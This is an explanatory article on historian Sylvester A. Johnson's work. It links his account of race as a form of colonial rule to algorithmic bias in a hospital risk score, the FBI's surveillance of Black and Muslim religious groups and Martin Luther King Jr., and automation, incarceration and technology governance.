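# Sylvester A. Johnson on racial bias, state surveillance and justice in AI systems

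## Johnson's career, his account of race, and how an algorithm can be biased

Sylvester A. Johnson is a historian of race and religion who also works on artificial intelligence. He chairs the Department of Black Studies at Northwestern University and leads the Corporation for Public Interest Technology, which he co-founded. (He is not the Sylvester Johnson who was police commissioner of Philadelphia.) He has studied how states used race and religion to govern Black people, including the FBI's surveillance of Black and Muslim religious groups. He has also warned about prisons and automation, and in 2026 he argued that people harmed by AI systems need the power to interrupt those systems.

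Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats groups of people differently and leaves one group worse off without good reason. Johnson has addressed it directly only a few times, mostly briefly. He has written far more about what race is, and his account of race leads to a different concern about AI from the one studied in most research on biased algorithms.

### Career

Virginia Tech's faculty profile, *Sylvester Johnson*, lists a bachelor's degree in chemistry and education from Florida A&M University, followed by a doctorate in contemporary religious thought from Union Theological Seminary. Johnson's first book, *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2004), won the American Academy of Religion's award for a first book. He then published *African American Religions, 1500–2000* (2015) and edited *The FBI and Religion* (2017) with Steven Weitzman.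 During his first period at Northwestern, he became a full professor and directed the Center for African American History. He also led a machine-learning project there from 2014 to 2017, with a team of 20 humanists and technologists. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's speaker biography, *Sylvester Johnson*, the team built a system to help scholars search a body of early English texts. It used named-entity recognition, which picks out the names of people and places, and topic modelling, which finds themes from words that tend to occur together. The system was only a proof of concept, but it gave Johnson some experience of building the kind of technology he criticises.

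He moved to Virginia Tech in 2017, where he founded and directed the Center for Humanities, ran the university's Tech for Humanity initiative, and became associate vice provost for public interest technology. This field covers the design, use and regulation of technology for public benefit, and the training of people to do that work. He also kept writing about empire. Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson Co-Edited ‘Religion and US Empire’* (2023) credits him with a chapter on Black Christian settlers in a 2022 volume he edited with Tisa Wenger. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) reports that he held the Kluge Chair in Technology and Society at the Library of Congress in 2024 and is writing a book on human identity in an age of intelligent machines. He has since returned to Northwestern, where he chairs Black Studies. In *About the Department*, he traces Black Studies there to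 the student protests of 1968. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Sylvester Johnson* lists him as chief executive of the Corporation for Public Interest Technology and treasurer of the Center's board. Northwestern has announced a talk by him, "Do Robots Have Souls?", for January 2027.

### Race as a form of rule

In *African American Religions, 1500–2000*, Johnson begins his account of race with colonialism, which he defines as "the political order that dominating polities administer over subjugated peoples". Colonialism, he writes, "is what makes race". He thinks people get the order wrong when they treat racism as a prejudice, a false or hostile belief about others that better information or manners might cure. Colonialism does not always produce race, since some colonial regimes never sort their subjects into races, but Johnson holds that race cannot form without the colonial kind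 of power. He therefore treats race as political, not as something defined by physical traits.

Johnson argues that Black Americans were a colonised people, because colonialism depends on a difference in power, not on distance. He calls the view that colonies must lie overseas the "saltwater fallacy", and points to the more than 300 Native American reservations inside the contiguous United States. Scholars have studied African Americans as victims of slavery, he argues, but seldom as a colonised people, because doing so would call into question the picture of the United States as a freedom-loving democracy to which Black people had always belonged. To explain how racism works, he draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault paid little attention to Europe's overseas colonies, but Johnson credits him with seeing that racism is something states do by creating political communities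 that exclude some people.

The historian Katharine Gerbner gives an example from colonial Barbados in *race*, an essay for The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion. In the island's slave code of 1661, the English colonists called themselves "Christians" and called Africans "negroes" or "slaves". The word "white" hardly mattered. Then free Black men began to join the Anglican church. Charles Cuffee, who was formerly enslaved, was baptized in 1677 and, as a free Christian, would have been eligible to vote. Slave-owning politicians responded by replacing "Christian" with "white" in their laws. In 1697 the assembly made whiteness a condition of voting, and in 1709 it specified that a white person could have no Black ancestry.

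The lawmakers didn't need to be mistaken about Cuffee to exclude him. They could know that he was free and baptised, and they changed the voting law because those facts qualified him under the old one. One island's voting law can't establish that every racial category began this way, but it is a clear example of what Johnson describes.

Johnson's most awkward example is Liberia, the West African state that free Black Americans settled in the nineteenth century to escape White rule. He argues that they won democratic freedom because their democracy was "a colonial project of racial governance" over the people already living there, with Christianity at its centre. Rulers and ruled were both of African descent, so calling that government racial makes sense if race is a way of ruling, but would be odd if race were a matter of appearance. Johnson admits that he finds some of his conclusions disturbing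 and hard to accept, and this must be one of them.

*Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named the book an Outstanding Academic Title. Cambridge University Press's listing for Johnson (2015) also quotes glowing journal reviews, as one would expect from a publisher. Park (2016), a historian who taught the book to master's students, gives a more mixed report in *Teaching Sylvester Johnson’s AFRICAN AMERICAN RELIGIONS, 1500-2000*. He admired it greatly, but he and his students noticed that for a book about religion it sometimes had little directly to say on the subject. It moves from commerce to governance and from migration to surveillance, often without connecting them to religious life. Park partly answers this criticism by explaining that Johnson uses religion to understand colonisation, rather than the reverse.

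That complaint matters little to a reader interested in AI, since the account of power is the part that might carry over. Park also found the book so dense that most of his students arrived at the seminar baffled, and this may matter more. Johnson warns that the claim that race is politics takes time to demonstrate and can't be settled in a few pages. Anyone who applies the definition in his introduction to software without reading further is using his conclusion without the five centuries of evidence behind it.

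### A hospital program that measured the wrong thing

Research on algorithmic bias usually starts much more narrowly, with a particular system and a group it treats worse. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known medical example in 2019. It isn't Johnson's example, but it clearly shows what most researchers mean by bias.

US hospitals run programs that give extra help to patients with complicated health needs, but places are limited, so hospitals have to choose among patients. The algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much money the health system would spend on them. It used cost as a proxy, or stand-in, for illness. Sicker people generally cost more, but spending also depends on whether a person can get care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that Black patients had less access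 to care. Less money was therefore spent on them, and the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of good health.

A hypothetical example shows how patients with equal scores can be unequally sick. Suppose the health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient but, because Black patients have poorer access to care, $800 on each condition of a Black patient. The program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. A White patient with four conditions gets in. A Black patient with the same four conditions has a predicted cost of $3,200 and would need a fifth condition to get in. Among patients who score exactly $4,000, the White patients therefore have four conditions each and the Black patients have five.

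Every prediction in this example is correct. The same was roughly true of the real system, which predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) points out. An auditor who checked predicted bills against actual bills would have found no racial gap. The bias came from the choice of what to predict, and an auditor could detect it only by comparing the scores with a separate measure of how ill people are.

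Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm selected for extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5 percent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* (2022) gives both figures but is a little imprecise in tying the increase to replacing the proxy. The higher figure comes from a simulation of who would qualify if the gap in sickness between Black and White patients closed. It estimates the effect of the bias, not the result of a hospital switching from cost to another measure. The study that produced these figures covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, and its results may not hold elsewhere, even though many other hospitals used the same kind of tool.

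Obermeyer's group later built a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. Other researchers have tried to make this kind of mistake easier to catch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool, AEquity, on the same problem, using it to find whether predicting total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions produces the least bias. The tool could identify the best choice from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. That would let a hospital check its proxy before building an algorithm around it.

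*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) quotes one insurer as saying it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. Bias can also start outside the software. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White ones, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), and any model that uses those readings will have the same error in its input.

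Leaving race out of a calculation is sometimes the safe course. Doctors are now re-examining formulas for kidney and lung function that corrected for race, many of which put Black patients at a disadvantage. But *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) found that a model using family history to estimate disease risk underestimated the risk for Black participants when it ignored race. The records left out more of their family history, so a blank was less informative for them than for others. When the model took race into account, the Black share of the people in the top half of predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Whether race belongs in a formula seems to depend on what has gone wrong with the data, so no general rule can settle it in advance.

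### Where the two ideas part

All of these medical cases assume that the system has a decent purpose. Nearly everyone agrees that the sickest patients should get the extra help. The algorithm failed to direct help to them because of a measurement problem, which a better label may fix.

Johnson's account of race suggests a kind of injustice that no choice of label would fix. This is an inference, since his book came out four years before the hospital study and doesn't discuss biased algorithms of this sort. If the Barbados assembly had kept a perfect database of everyone's ancestry, the voting law of 1697 would have excluded exactly the people the lawmakers wanted to exclude, and an audit for accuracy would have found no errors. If race is a form of rule, an accurate system can still serve an unjust purpose, and making it more accurate may make things worse.

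A corrected score would give more Black patients a place in the hospital's program, but it wouldn't change the unequal access to care that kept spending on them low. Someone who thinks of bias as measurement error can reasonably consider the problem solved once the scores track illness. Following Johnson, one would still want to know who decides how care is distributed and why those patients have so little say in it.

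But it would be a mistake simply to call the hospital program racial rule. In the book, Johnson uses the idea in a fairly specific sense, the exclusion of a people from the political community, and a risk score for extra nursing is very different from a voting law. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* describes the discrimination as unintentional. If every disparity counts as racial rule, we can no longer use the idea to distinguish a badly chosen label from a law meant to exclude, which is most of its value here. The measurement view also has the practical advantage that a hospital can act on it quickly.

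Johnson's idea fits better where a state decides whom to watch or lock up, though even there error and rule can be hard to separate. Johnson (2016), in *Black History, American Islam, and National Security*, describes a wide gap between the religious lives of Black Muslims and the threat the FBI saw in them. At first, this seems like something better information could have fixed.

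## To 2017: the FBI's surveillance of Black and Muslim religious groups

The FBI's own staff reported more than once that a group or leader posed no real threat, but the surveillance continued for years. Johnson wrote about two such cases, the Moorish Science Temple of America and Martin Luther King Jr., for a book he edited with Steven Weitzman, a scholar of Hebrew and Semitic literature at the University of Pennsylvania.

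Johnson and Weitzman's *The FBI and Religion* (2017) collects fifteen essays on the Bureau, from its beginnings before the First World War to its surveillance of Muslims after September 11, 2001. According to Green's *How the FBI Is Hobbled by Religious Illiteracy* (2017), they argue that the Bureau shaped American religious history through its investigations and rhetoric, and that its clashes with religious groups weren't isolated mishaps. The book covers the period before 9/11 much more fully than the years after. In his review for Reading Religion, also titled *The FBI and Religion*, Michael Yandell counts only about 45 of 290 pages on the later years.

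### The Moorish Science Temple

Noble Drew Ali, a Muslim missionary born in North Carolina, built up the Moorish Science Temple in Chicago in the 1920s. He taught Black Americans that they were really Moors and that Islam was their original religion. Members wore the fez, took the names Bey or El, carried nationality cards and refused to call themselves Negroes.

*Muslim American Dissent and U.S. Politics Before and After 9/11* (Curtis, 2012), a lecture by a historian of American Islam, traces the government's suspicion to a fear of foreign alliances. Officials between the wars worried that immigrants of colour would spread Bolshevism and anticolonialism among Black Americans. By the early 1940s, thousands of Black Americans, Muslim or not, hoped Japan would invade the West Coast and free them from American racism. In 1940 the FBI investigated whether the Temple was spreading Japanese propaganda,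 but failed to establish that its members were pro-Japanese.

The FBI's investigation continued. In December 1942 an agent went to Columbus, Indiana, to ask Black residents about Reuben and Ophelia Frazier, farmers in their sixties who had left the Baptist church for the Temple. The visit was part of a nationwide inquiry into draft evasion and sedition. Judith Weisenfeld, a scholar of religion at Princeton, recounts the case in *Tuning the religio-racial mind* (The Immanent Frame, 2022). At Thanksgiving in 1935, Reuben had opened a suitcase of fezzes, satin trousers and flags in front of his family and announced that he had found his true identity. Agents centred their account on this episode. The neighbours also said he no longer believed in "God and justice from the white race", a political opinion that hardly amounted to sedition.

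Weisenfeld also found the draft record of Alphonse Bentley Bey, a Temple member in Philadelphia. When he registered in 1942, he rejected the category "Negro" and gave his complexion as olive. The registrar added the note "I think this registrant is a Negro." The official was enforcing a racial category against a man's own account of himself, which is close to what Johnson means by race as a form of rule.

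The FBI investigated the Temple again in 1953, for sedition and draft violations, but the Justice Department decided that the draft case didn't warrant prosecution. The Bureau's file on the group is 3,117 pages long. Johnson also describes a manual that the FBI wrote in the 1950s to prepare agents for dealing with Black Muslims.

The government went further against the Nation of Islam, a larger movement that the Temple had influenced. Prosecutors charged its leader, Elijah Muhammad, with sedition in 1942. They lost that case but convicted him of draft evasion, and he went to prison. Later the Justice Department argued that the Nation's followers in prison had no right to hold services because the Nation was a "cult" and a political organisation. According to Curtis, the government had trouble persuading judges of this but persuaded the public.

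In the 1950s, immigrant Muslims got a much warmer reception than Black Muslims. Many of the immigrants were Syrian-Lebanese, and other Americans had come to see them as white ethnics whose faith was a healthy part of their heritage, while dismissing Black Muslims as fakes. This difference in treatment between people of the same religion supports Johnson's argument about racial bias. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the Nation of Islam also loudly opposed American foreign policy and from the 1950s was the most prominent Black organisation doing so.

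### Martin Luther King Jr.

The FBI opened a file on King in July 1959 but gathered nothing on him for the next 22 months. Its interest grew in 1962, when, according to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*, informants told the Bureau that Stanley Levison, a New York lawyer and one of King's closest advisers, was a communist. That year the FBI opened a security investigation of King and his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), suspecting that communists were guiding them.

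There was some reason to look into this. King did listen to Levison, and in June 1963 President Kennedy took King into the White House Rose Garden to warn him about Levison and an SCLC employee, Jack O'Dell. According to the journalist Victor Navasky, cited in The New York Review of Books, King agreed to break with both men, O'Dell left the SCLC, and King later resumed his friendship with Levison.

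The FBI continued to treat King as a threat after its own staff reported little communist influence. The National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination* contains the account of a House committee that investigated King's murder in the late 1970s. In April 1962 the FBI's Atlanta office reported that communists had no significant influence on King. J. Edgar Hoover, the Bureau's director, still had King's name put on an index of people who might act against the national interest in an emergency. In August 1963 the Domestic Intelligence Division concluded that the Communist Party had tried very hard to win over Black Americans and had largely failed. Hoover replied that the same division had once told him Fidel Castro wasn't a communist. Within days, after King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the division's head, William Sullivan, wrote that Hoover was right and that the FBI must mark King as the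 most dangerous Black leader of the future.

Sullivan had no new evidence. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, confirms that the Bureau changed its position even though the facts had not changed significantly.

The FBI then watched King closely. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, authorised wiretaps, and the electronic surveillance lasted from October 1963 to June 1966. Agents hid a microphone in King's room at the Willard Hotel in Washington and at least fourteen more in hotel rooms around the country over the next two years. They went through his tax returns and looked for a secret foreign bank account. Headquarters had told the agents listening in to pay special attention to communist contacts, but they also recorded private conversations, and collecting damaging personal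 material became a main aim.

King's case was unusual because the FBI relied on microphones. In a sample of domestic intelligence cases, the Church Committee found that the FBI used informants, who reported on people they knew, in 83 percent and electronic surveillance in 5 percent.

In December 1963 officials met for nine hours at FBI headquarters to discuss "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". Late in 1964 the Bureau mailed King a tape from the hotel microphones with an anonymous letter, which gave him 34 days to do the "one thing left" for him. His associates said he understood this as an attempt to make him kill himself. According to the Church Committee, the FBI also asked Cardinal Spellman to get King's audience with the Pope cancelled, pressed two colleges not to honour him, and tried to block a possible $3 million Ford Foundation grant to the SCLC. In March 1968 agents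 still had instructions to neutralise him, now because he might become a "messiah" of Black nationalism if he ever gave up nonviolence.

If the FBI had mainly feared that communists were manipulating King, it could have tried to protect him. In February 1962, Sullivan's staff asked whether to warn him about an adviser. Hoover refused, writing that "King is no good anyway", although the Justice Department later passed on the warning. The King Institute's *Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* quotes the Senate committee's staff, who thought it a "curious tactic" for the FBI to discredit the communists' supposed target instead of protecting him.

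### Hoover's grudge or a wider system

The House committee concluded that the FBI's campaign against King was so long and intense only because Hoover personally disliked him, and that national security was a "convenient rationalization". King had criticised the FBI for employing few Black agents and neglecting civil rights cases in the South.

Johnson disputes the view that Hoover's personality explains the FBI's campaign. In his chapter on King, which Reading Religion quotes, he asks how it could explain the repressive conduct of other law enforcement agencies across the country. He calls the campaign "one element within a larger superstructure of state-sponsored racism".

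The Senate's evidence supports Johnson well on the choice of targets. COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme for disrupting domestic groups, had a branch for what it called Black Nationalist "Hate Groups", which included the nonviolent SCLC. The branch's supervisor admitted that it covered many organisations that one might not call Black nationalist but "which were in fact primarily black". Hoover's feud with King can't explain why, in 1970, the FBI ordered investigations of every Black Student Union, whether or not its members had ever been involved in disorder.

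But COINTELPRO also had branches targeting communists, the Socialist Workers Party, the student left and the Ku Klux Klan. Informants infiltrated the women's liberation movement, and the FBI collected material on the right-wing John Birch Society. The Church Committee put much of the blame on presidents, attorneys general and members of Congress who gave the agencies vague mandates and failed to supervise them. Racism seems to have made Black organisations targets as a class, while weak oversight helps explain why the FBI targeted so many other groups as well.

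The FBI kept investigating despite poor results. It investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for over twenty-five years and found nothing to contradict a report from the first year that the organisation tended to avoid communists. In 1974, only 1.3 percent of the 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals, or roughly 230, led to prosecution and conviction.

Johnson later worried that histories like this make Black activists look passive. In *Red Squads and Black Radicals*, Johnson (2020) examines the state's records of the SCLC's 1966 Chicago campaign and the 1968 Poor People's Campaign. He argues that the activists permanently changed the politics of race despite the effort to destroy them, and that the files themselves are evidence of this.

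### Friendly churches and religion scholars

Hoover, a former Sunday school teacher, saw the Cold War as a religious struggle, and many religious leaders gladly joined him. The FBI historian Athan Theoharis, in *God and Man at the FBI*, his review of the book for Reason, notes that conservative ministers such as Carl McIntire and Billy James Hargis spread the Bureau's message and that the Bureau drew recruits from their circles. Catholics and Mormons also became agents. Liberal Protestant churches fared worse because Hoover regarded their work for peace and civil rights as subversive. Copulsky (2018), in *How the FBI has shaped American religion*, reports that one contributor suggests this helped weaken those churches and strengthen the religious right.

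So the FBI also divided white Christians into friends and enemies according to their politics. The people it watched sometimes needed its help. Civil rights workers depended on the Bureau to investigate racial crimes, and it made arrests after three of them were murdered in Mississippi in 1964. Weitzman told Green that the FBI's work against hate crimes should be considered too, and that he has a lot of empathy for an agency that must protect both liberty and lives.

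In 1993 the FBI besieged the Branch Davidians, a Christian sect, near Waco, Texas, and rebuffed two religion scholars who offered to help negotiate. The siege ended in an assault and a fire in which 76 people died, by Copulsky's figure. Afterwards the Bureau began asking scholars for advice and officially accepted that militant religious speech doesn't necessarily mean an intention to commit violence. Theoharis treats this as a significant shift, though agents went on monitoring such groups. The chapters on Muslims after 9/11 left Copulsky with little confidence that the FBI had learned much.

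### Muslims after 9/11

Weitzman explains that before 2001 the FBI's job was mainly to investigate crimes. After the September 11 attacks, the government expected it to detect crimes in advance, which required new kinds of intelligence gathering. Officials also loosened the investigative guidelines they had tightened after the scandals of the 1970s.

Curtis sees old techniques in what followed. The authorities rounded up 1,200 people in the first days, wiretapped citizens without a judge's approval and raided Muslim charities. They falsely accused a lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, and an army captain, James Yee, of aiding terrorists. A later plan, under President Obama, was to train teachers and students to spot potential extremists. One official's warning signs included using the word "infidel" and watching extremist videos. These signs are proxies, much like the hospital's use of cost, and would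 presumably flag many teenagers who are only rebellious.

This case differs from the earlier ones in an important way, because al-Qaeda had just carried out a mass killing, whereas Curtis finds no evidence that the Nation of Islam was ever close to leading a violent revolution. The FBI also continued to watch Black activists. In 2017 it warned of "Black Identity Extremists" who might attack police officers. Sapelo Square's *Looking Back to COINTELPRO in the Age of “Black Identity Extremism”* (2017) objected that the Bureau was reviving COINTELPRO's way of thinking instead of investigating the police abuses behind the protests. However, the warning and its label don't by themselves prove that the FBI had resumed a campaign of sabotage.

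### From name indexes to face recognition

Johnson doesn't seem to have connected this history to AI. He came closest in 2016, when he remarked that American counterintelligence now flourishes on a far larger scale than ever before, but he mentioned neither AI nor databases there. The comparison is still worth trying, partly because surveillance involved computers early on. The Church Committee found that the CIA had indexed some 300,000 people in a computer system between 1967 and 1973, while the FBI's General Name Index let agents look up anyone who appeared in its files.

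US immigration agents now have Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces. Face recognition software compares a new photograph with stored ones and looks for a likely match. In June 2026, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted to give its face recognition technology to thousands of police officers. Techdirt, which plainly opposes the policy, calls the technology "unproven", but judging its accuracy would require an error rate. Judging whether it is biased would also require figures on whom agents choose to scan.

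The planned expansion and the sharing of records both resemble what the Senate committee saw in the 1970s, when programmes with limited goals kept growing. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses Maine court records to show how another agency, Customs and Border Protection, can screen people at the border using data that ICE recorded for its own purposes.

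Face searches differ greatly from the FBI's surveillance, though. The FBI needed informants, and months or years, to learn about someone's opinions and friendships. A face search needs only a photograph and a database, so officers can use it on strangers, but a match identifies a person without revealing their beliefs. COINTELPRO also set out to wreck marriages and careers in secret, which goes far beyond identifying people.

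Face recognition can mistake one person for another, and better software should make that rarer. The FBI's surveillance of King went wrong in a different way. The bureau knew who he was, where he was staying and, from its own analysts, that communists had little influence on his movement.

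## 2017 to 2023: prisons, automation and the call for humanists to govern technology

After moving to Virginia Tech in 2017, Johnson began to ask what automation might do to people an economy no longer needs. He gave his answer in *Technology Innovation and AI Ethics* (2019), an essay for research librarians, and in a follow-up interview with its publisher, the Association of Research Libraries.

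### From lost jobs to prisons

Johnson expects digital technology to add about $100 trillion to the world economy over ten years, about $15 trillion of it from AI, and most of the gain to go to a few companies in the United States and China. Meanwhile, machines are taking over more work, including well-paid work. If decent jobs disappeared quickly, millions of people who had been middle class or better would become poor. They would be living in a country whose politics already encourages contempt for the poor.

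In the essay he predicts only that this would end disastrously for most people. He discusses prisons more directly in the interview, where he says the US carceral system (prisons, jails and detention, with the policing and supervision that send people there) treats millions of people as expendable. Unless the country changes course, he says, "we will likely extend this expendability to new populations". He doesn't explain whether he expects the state to lock up the unemployed or just abandon them, though abandonment is much easier to believe.

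Johnson's claims about wealth and jobs are forecasts. The $15 trillion is close to an estimate by the consultancy PwC, while the $100 trillion comes from a separate study, so it isn't safe to treat the first as part of the second, as Johnson does. Neither total shows who will get the money, so he relies on predictions by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee. His only current evidence on jobs is that AI was already replacing people in finance and healthcare, and he cites no source for it.

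His claim about prisons is different because it describes the present, and anyone can check it.

### The figures on his slides

Johnson had already used figures to support this argument in a talk at Virginia Tech. The university's archive record, *Keynote* (2017), dates the talk to 28 November 2017. Nobody recorded it, but the slides survive as *The University and Our Human Future*, though they list no sources.

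One slide gives the number of people incarcerated in the United States as 2.4 million. The official count for 2017 was about a tenth lower, at 2,153,600 (Gann and Kaeble, 2025, *Correctional Populations in the United States, 2023*). A broader definition might explain some of the gap, since the official count covers only prisons and local jails. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026) also includes youth facilities, immigration detention and several smaller systems, and its total for March 2026 is nearly 2 million. The official count fell to 1,697,000 in 2020 and rose to 1,852,900 by the end of 2023, still 14 percent below 2017.

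The slide also puts the Black incarceration rate at 11 times the White rate, which looks wrong as a national figure. The Prison Policy Initiative (2024), a research and advocacy group, puts the ratio at six. In local jails alone, it was about four in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The gap has narrowed, but not by enough to explain the slide's figure. Drug Policy Facts' *Imprisonment Rates In the US By Race, Gender, and Ethnicity* quotes official data showing that the imprisonment rate fell by 33 percent for Black adults and 22 percent for White adults over the decade to 2023. If the ratio is six now, those declines imply it was about seven a decade earlier. Johnson may have taken his number from a narrower group, such as young men.

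A sixfold gap is still very large, and roughly 1 in 82 Black adults was serving a prison sentence of more than a year in 2023. Johnson also gives the United States the "number one spot" for incarceration, but the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, now finds that a few countries lock up a larger share of their people. Neither correction much weakens his point that the country imprisons a great many people, and Black people at a far higher rate than White people.

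The employment figures are much less reliable. In his slides, Johnson gives a full-time employment rate of 60 percent in 2017 and warns that it "could drop to 9%" by 2030 because of automation. He doesn't say whether the rate covers all adults or only those of working age, so even the 2017 figure is hard to check. Such a drop would eliminate 85 percent of full-time employment in 13 years. Johnson presents it as a possibility, not a prediction, but an audience would need to know who had calculated it, and how, before giving it any weight. He left the projection out of the 2019 essay, where he wrote only about what would happen if jobs fell rapidly.

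### Would the unemployed be next?

Even if the job losses happened, Johnson would still have to show that the state would treat laid-off office workers as it treats prisoners. Bail is one plausible way this could happen. Sawyer and colleagues count 465,000 people held awaiting trial. The median bail is $10,000, and people who stay in jail because they can't pay it tend to have yearly incomes not far above that. Someone who has lost a salary is therefore more likely to stay locked up, but only if they are arrested first.

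In 2020 the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, yet the number of people in prisons and jails fell by nearly a fifth in a year. Mass unemployment therefore doesn't always increase incarceration, though 2020 is a poor test of whether it usually does, because the pandemic also cut arrests and slowed the courts.

Immigration is a better example for Johnson. His 2017 slide noted that the system was targeting undocumented families. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of people in immigration detention on a given day rose by 58 percent, accounting for almost all of the recent growth in the incarcerated population, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *New Mass Incarceration* (2026). So the country can extend detention to more people very quickly. But the government did this as immigration policy, and automation had nothing to do with it. Unlike laid-off accountants, who can vote,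 the people it detained were mostly outside the political community already. This fits Johnson's older account of race as a form of rule better than it fits his forecast about jobs.

### Machines that decide

The only case on the slide titled "AI and Carceral Practices" is that of Micah Johnson, a gunman who killed five police officers in Dallas in July 2016. Police killed him with an explosive carried by a robot. Sylvester Johnson used the case again in a 2021 lecture at Lafayette College as an example of technology that could threaten people if nobody regulates it properly. Katsipoutis-Varkanis, who reported on the lecture for the college, writes that the officers used the robot "remotely".

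That word matters because it means that officers chose the target and the moment, and the robot made no decisions. The case shows that police can kill a suspect from a safe distance and can turn a machine built for bomb disposal into a weapon at short notice. It isn't evidence about AI, but if anything it shows the limits of a common safeguard for AI, the human in the loop, who reviews or can override an automated decision. Humans made every decision in Dallas, and people can still disagree about whether the killing was right. Another example from Johnson's lecture, an American air-to-ground missile, suits his purpose better. A person launches it, but it can then pursue the target and select how to strike without further instructions.

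In the interview, Johnson goes further, saying that "machines have never before made decisions about our lives and our society". He warns against the complacent view that none of this is new. Much of it does have precedents, however. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 factors to predict who would violate parole, and the state's parole officials were using such predictions by the 1930s. Lenders began buying credit-scoring formulas in the late 1950s.

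People still made the final decisions with the criminal justice software in use when Johnson spoke, which weakens a reply he could make, that a formula is not a machine and a parole board was free to ignore it. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe describes judges using algorithms to help set sentences and parole boards using them to help decide on release. In credit, a lender could apply a cut-off score almost automatically decades before machine learning.

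Secrecy was part of what had changed by then. *How Personal Data and Algorithms Send People to Prison*, from the Detroit public radio station WDET, discusses a Wisconsin man whose six-year sentence the state's supreme court upheld. The case involved a risk score from a program called COMPAS, and he couldn't challenge the formula because it was a trade secret. Modern systems also use far more data and can act without waiting for a person to approve. These are good reasons for concern, and Johnson doesn't need to claim that nothing like this had happened before. A longer history of officials scoring people would fit his work as a historian of state power.

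Johnson knew about these uses. In January 2020 he talked on the public radio show *With Good Reason* about algorithms that help determine prison sentences and eligibility for public assistance, according to Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson Featured on ‘With Good Reason’* (2020). Either use would have been a better example for a slide than the Dallas robot.

### Fetishism and who counts as human

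In his Lafayette lecture on 21 April 2021 (Lafayette College, 2021), Johnson connected intelligent machines to the history of slavery. European merchants began trading with West Africans in the fifteenth century, at first for goods and soon for people. They claimed that Africans believed lifeless objects could behave like persons, and Europeans came to call this supposed error "fetishism". Over about 400 years, it grew into an influential theory of culture. According to this theory, Africans couldn't tell a thing from a person, so their reason must be inferior. Europeans could use this supposed inferiority to excuse enslaving them.

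Those making this accusation were themselves buying and selling people as things. Johnson had made part of this argument in his 2015 essay *Giving up the Ghost?*. He wrote that Western thinkers had long treated the ability to reason as the mark of a human being, and that colonial elites mocked Africans and Native Americans for dealing with objects as if they were people. Western companies now sell objects that can talk, and customers hold conversations with them.

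Johnson claims the theory "functioned to justify" slavery, which is more modest than saying it caused slavery. In his chronology, the trade came early and the theory took centuries to develop. The merchants presumably wanted the profits anyway, and the theory made the trade easier to defend.

From this history he concludes that the question of who or what counts as human is "ultimately a political one". He expects money, a seizure of power, or some form of accountability to the most vulnerable people to settle it. This is convincing about legal status. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot, while denying it to millions of immigrants, and no discovery about Sophia's mind lay behind the decision. Whether a machine can feel anything is a separate question, which no vote can answer. The Chautauquan Daily's *Sylvester A. Johnson to talk work on human-centered approaches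 to tech* (2024) gives the tentative title of his book on human identity as *Do Robots Have Souls?*

### What he wanted done

Johnson's main remedy is for humanists, meaning scholars of subjects such as history, philosophy and religion, to guide the design, use and regulation of technology, not only comment on it afterwards. He also wants universities to spend more on the humanities and bring many more women and racial minorities into technology. In 2019 he saw no regulatory framework for technological innovation, a gap that lawmakers in several places have since begun to fill.

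Johnson explains his reasoning about diversity in Virginia Tech's *Future-Proofing the Future*. He says technology is a tool, and "if you just let it function in accord ..." it will produce institutional inequity. He argues that people from different backgrounds are more likely to notice and correct this. That seems right for the hospital program, where somebody who knew how hard it was for Black patients to get care might have objected to using cost. But a diverse team can also build an effective tool for finding people the state shouldn't be looking for.

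He also wants ordinary people to have a share in their data. In the interview he credits the musician will.i.am with the contrast between "data monarchy", in which a few companies control data and keep the profits, and "data democracy", in which many people share the ownership and earnings. Data democracy would spread some of the wealth that worries him, but being paid for a record of your movements doesn't stop the police from obtaining it. In the essay Johnson asks how much data is too much for anyone to hold, and whether data sets should be public so that nobody can sell them. Making them public could be far worse for privacy. It's a little surprising that a historian of FBI surveillance says more here about who profits from data than about who should never collect it.

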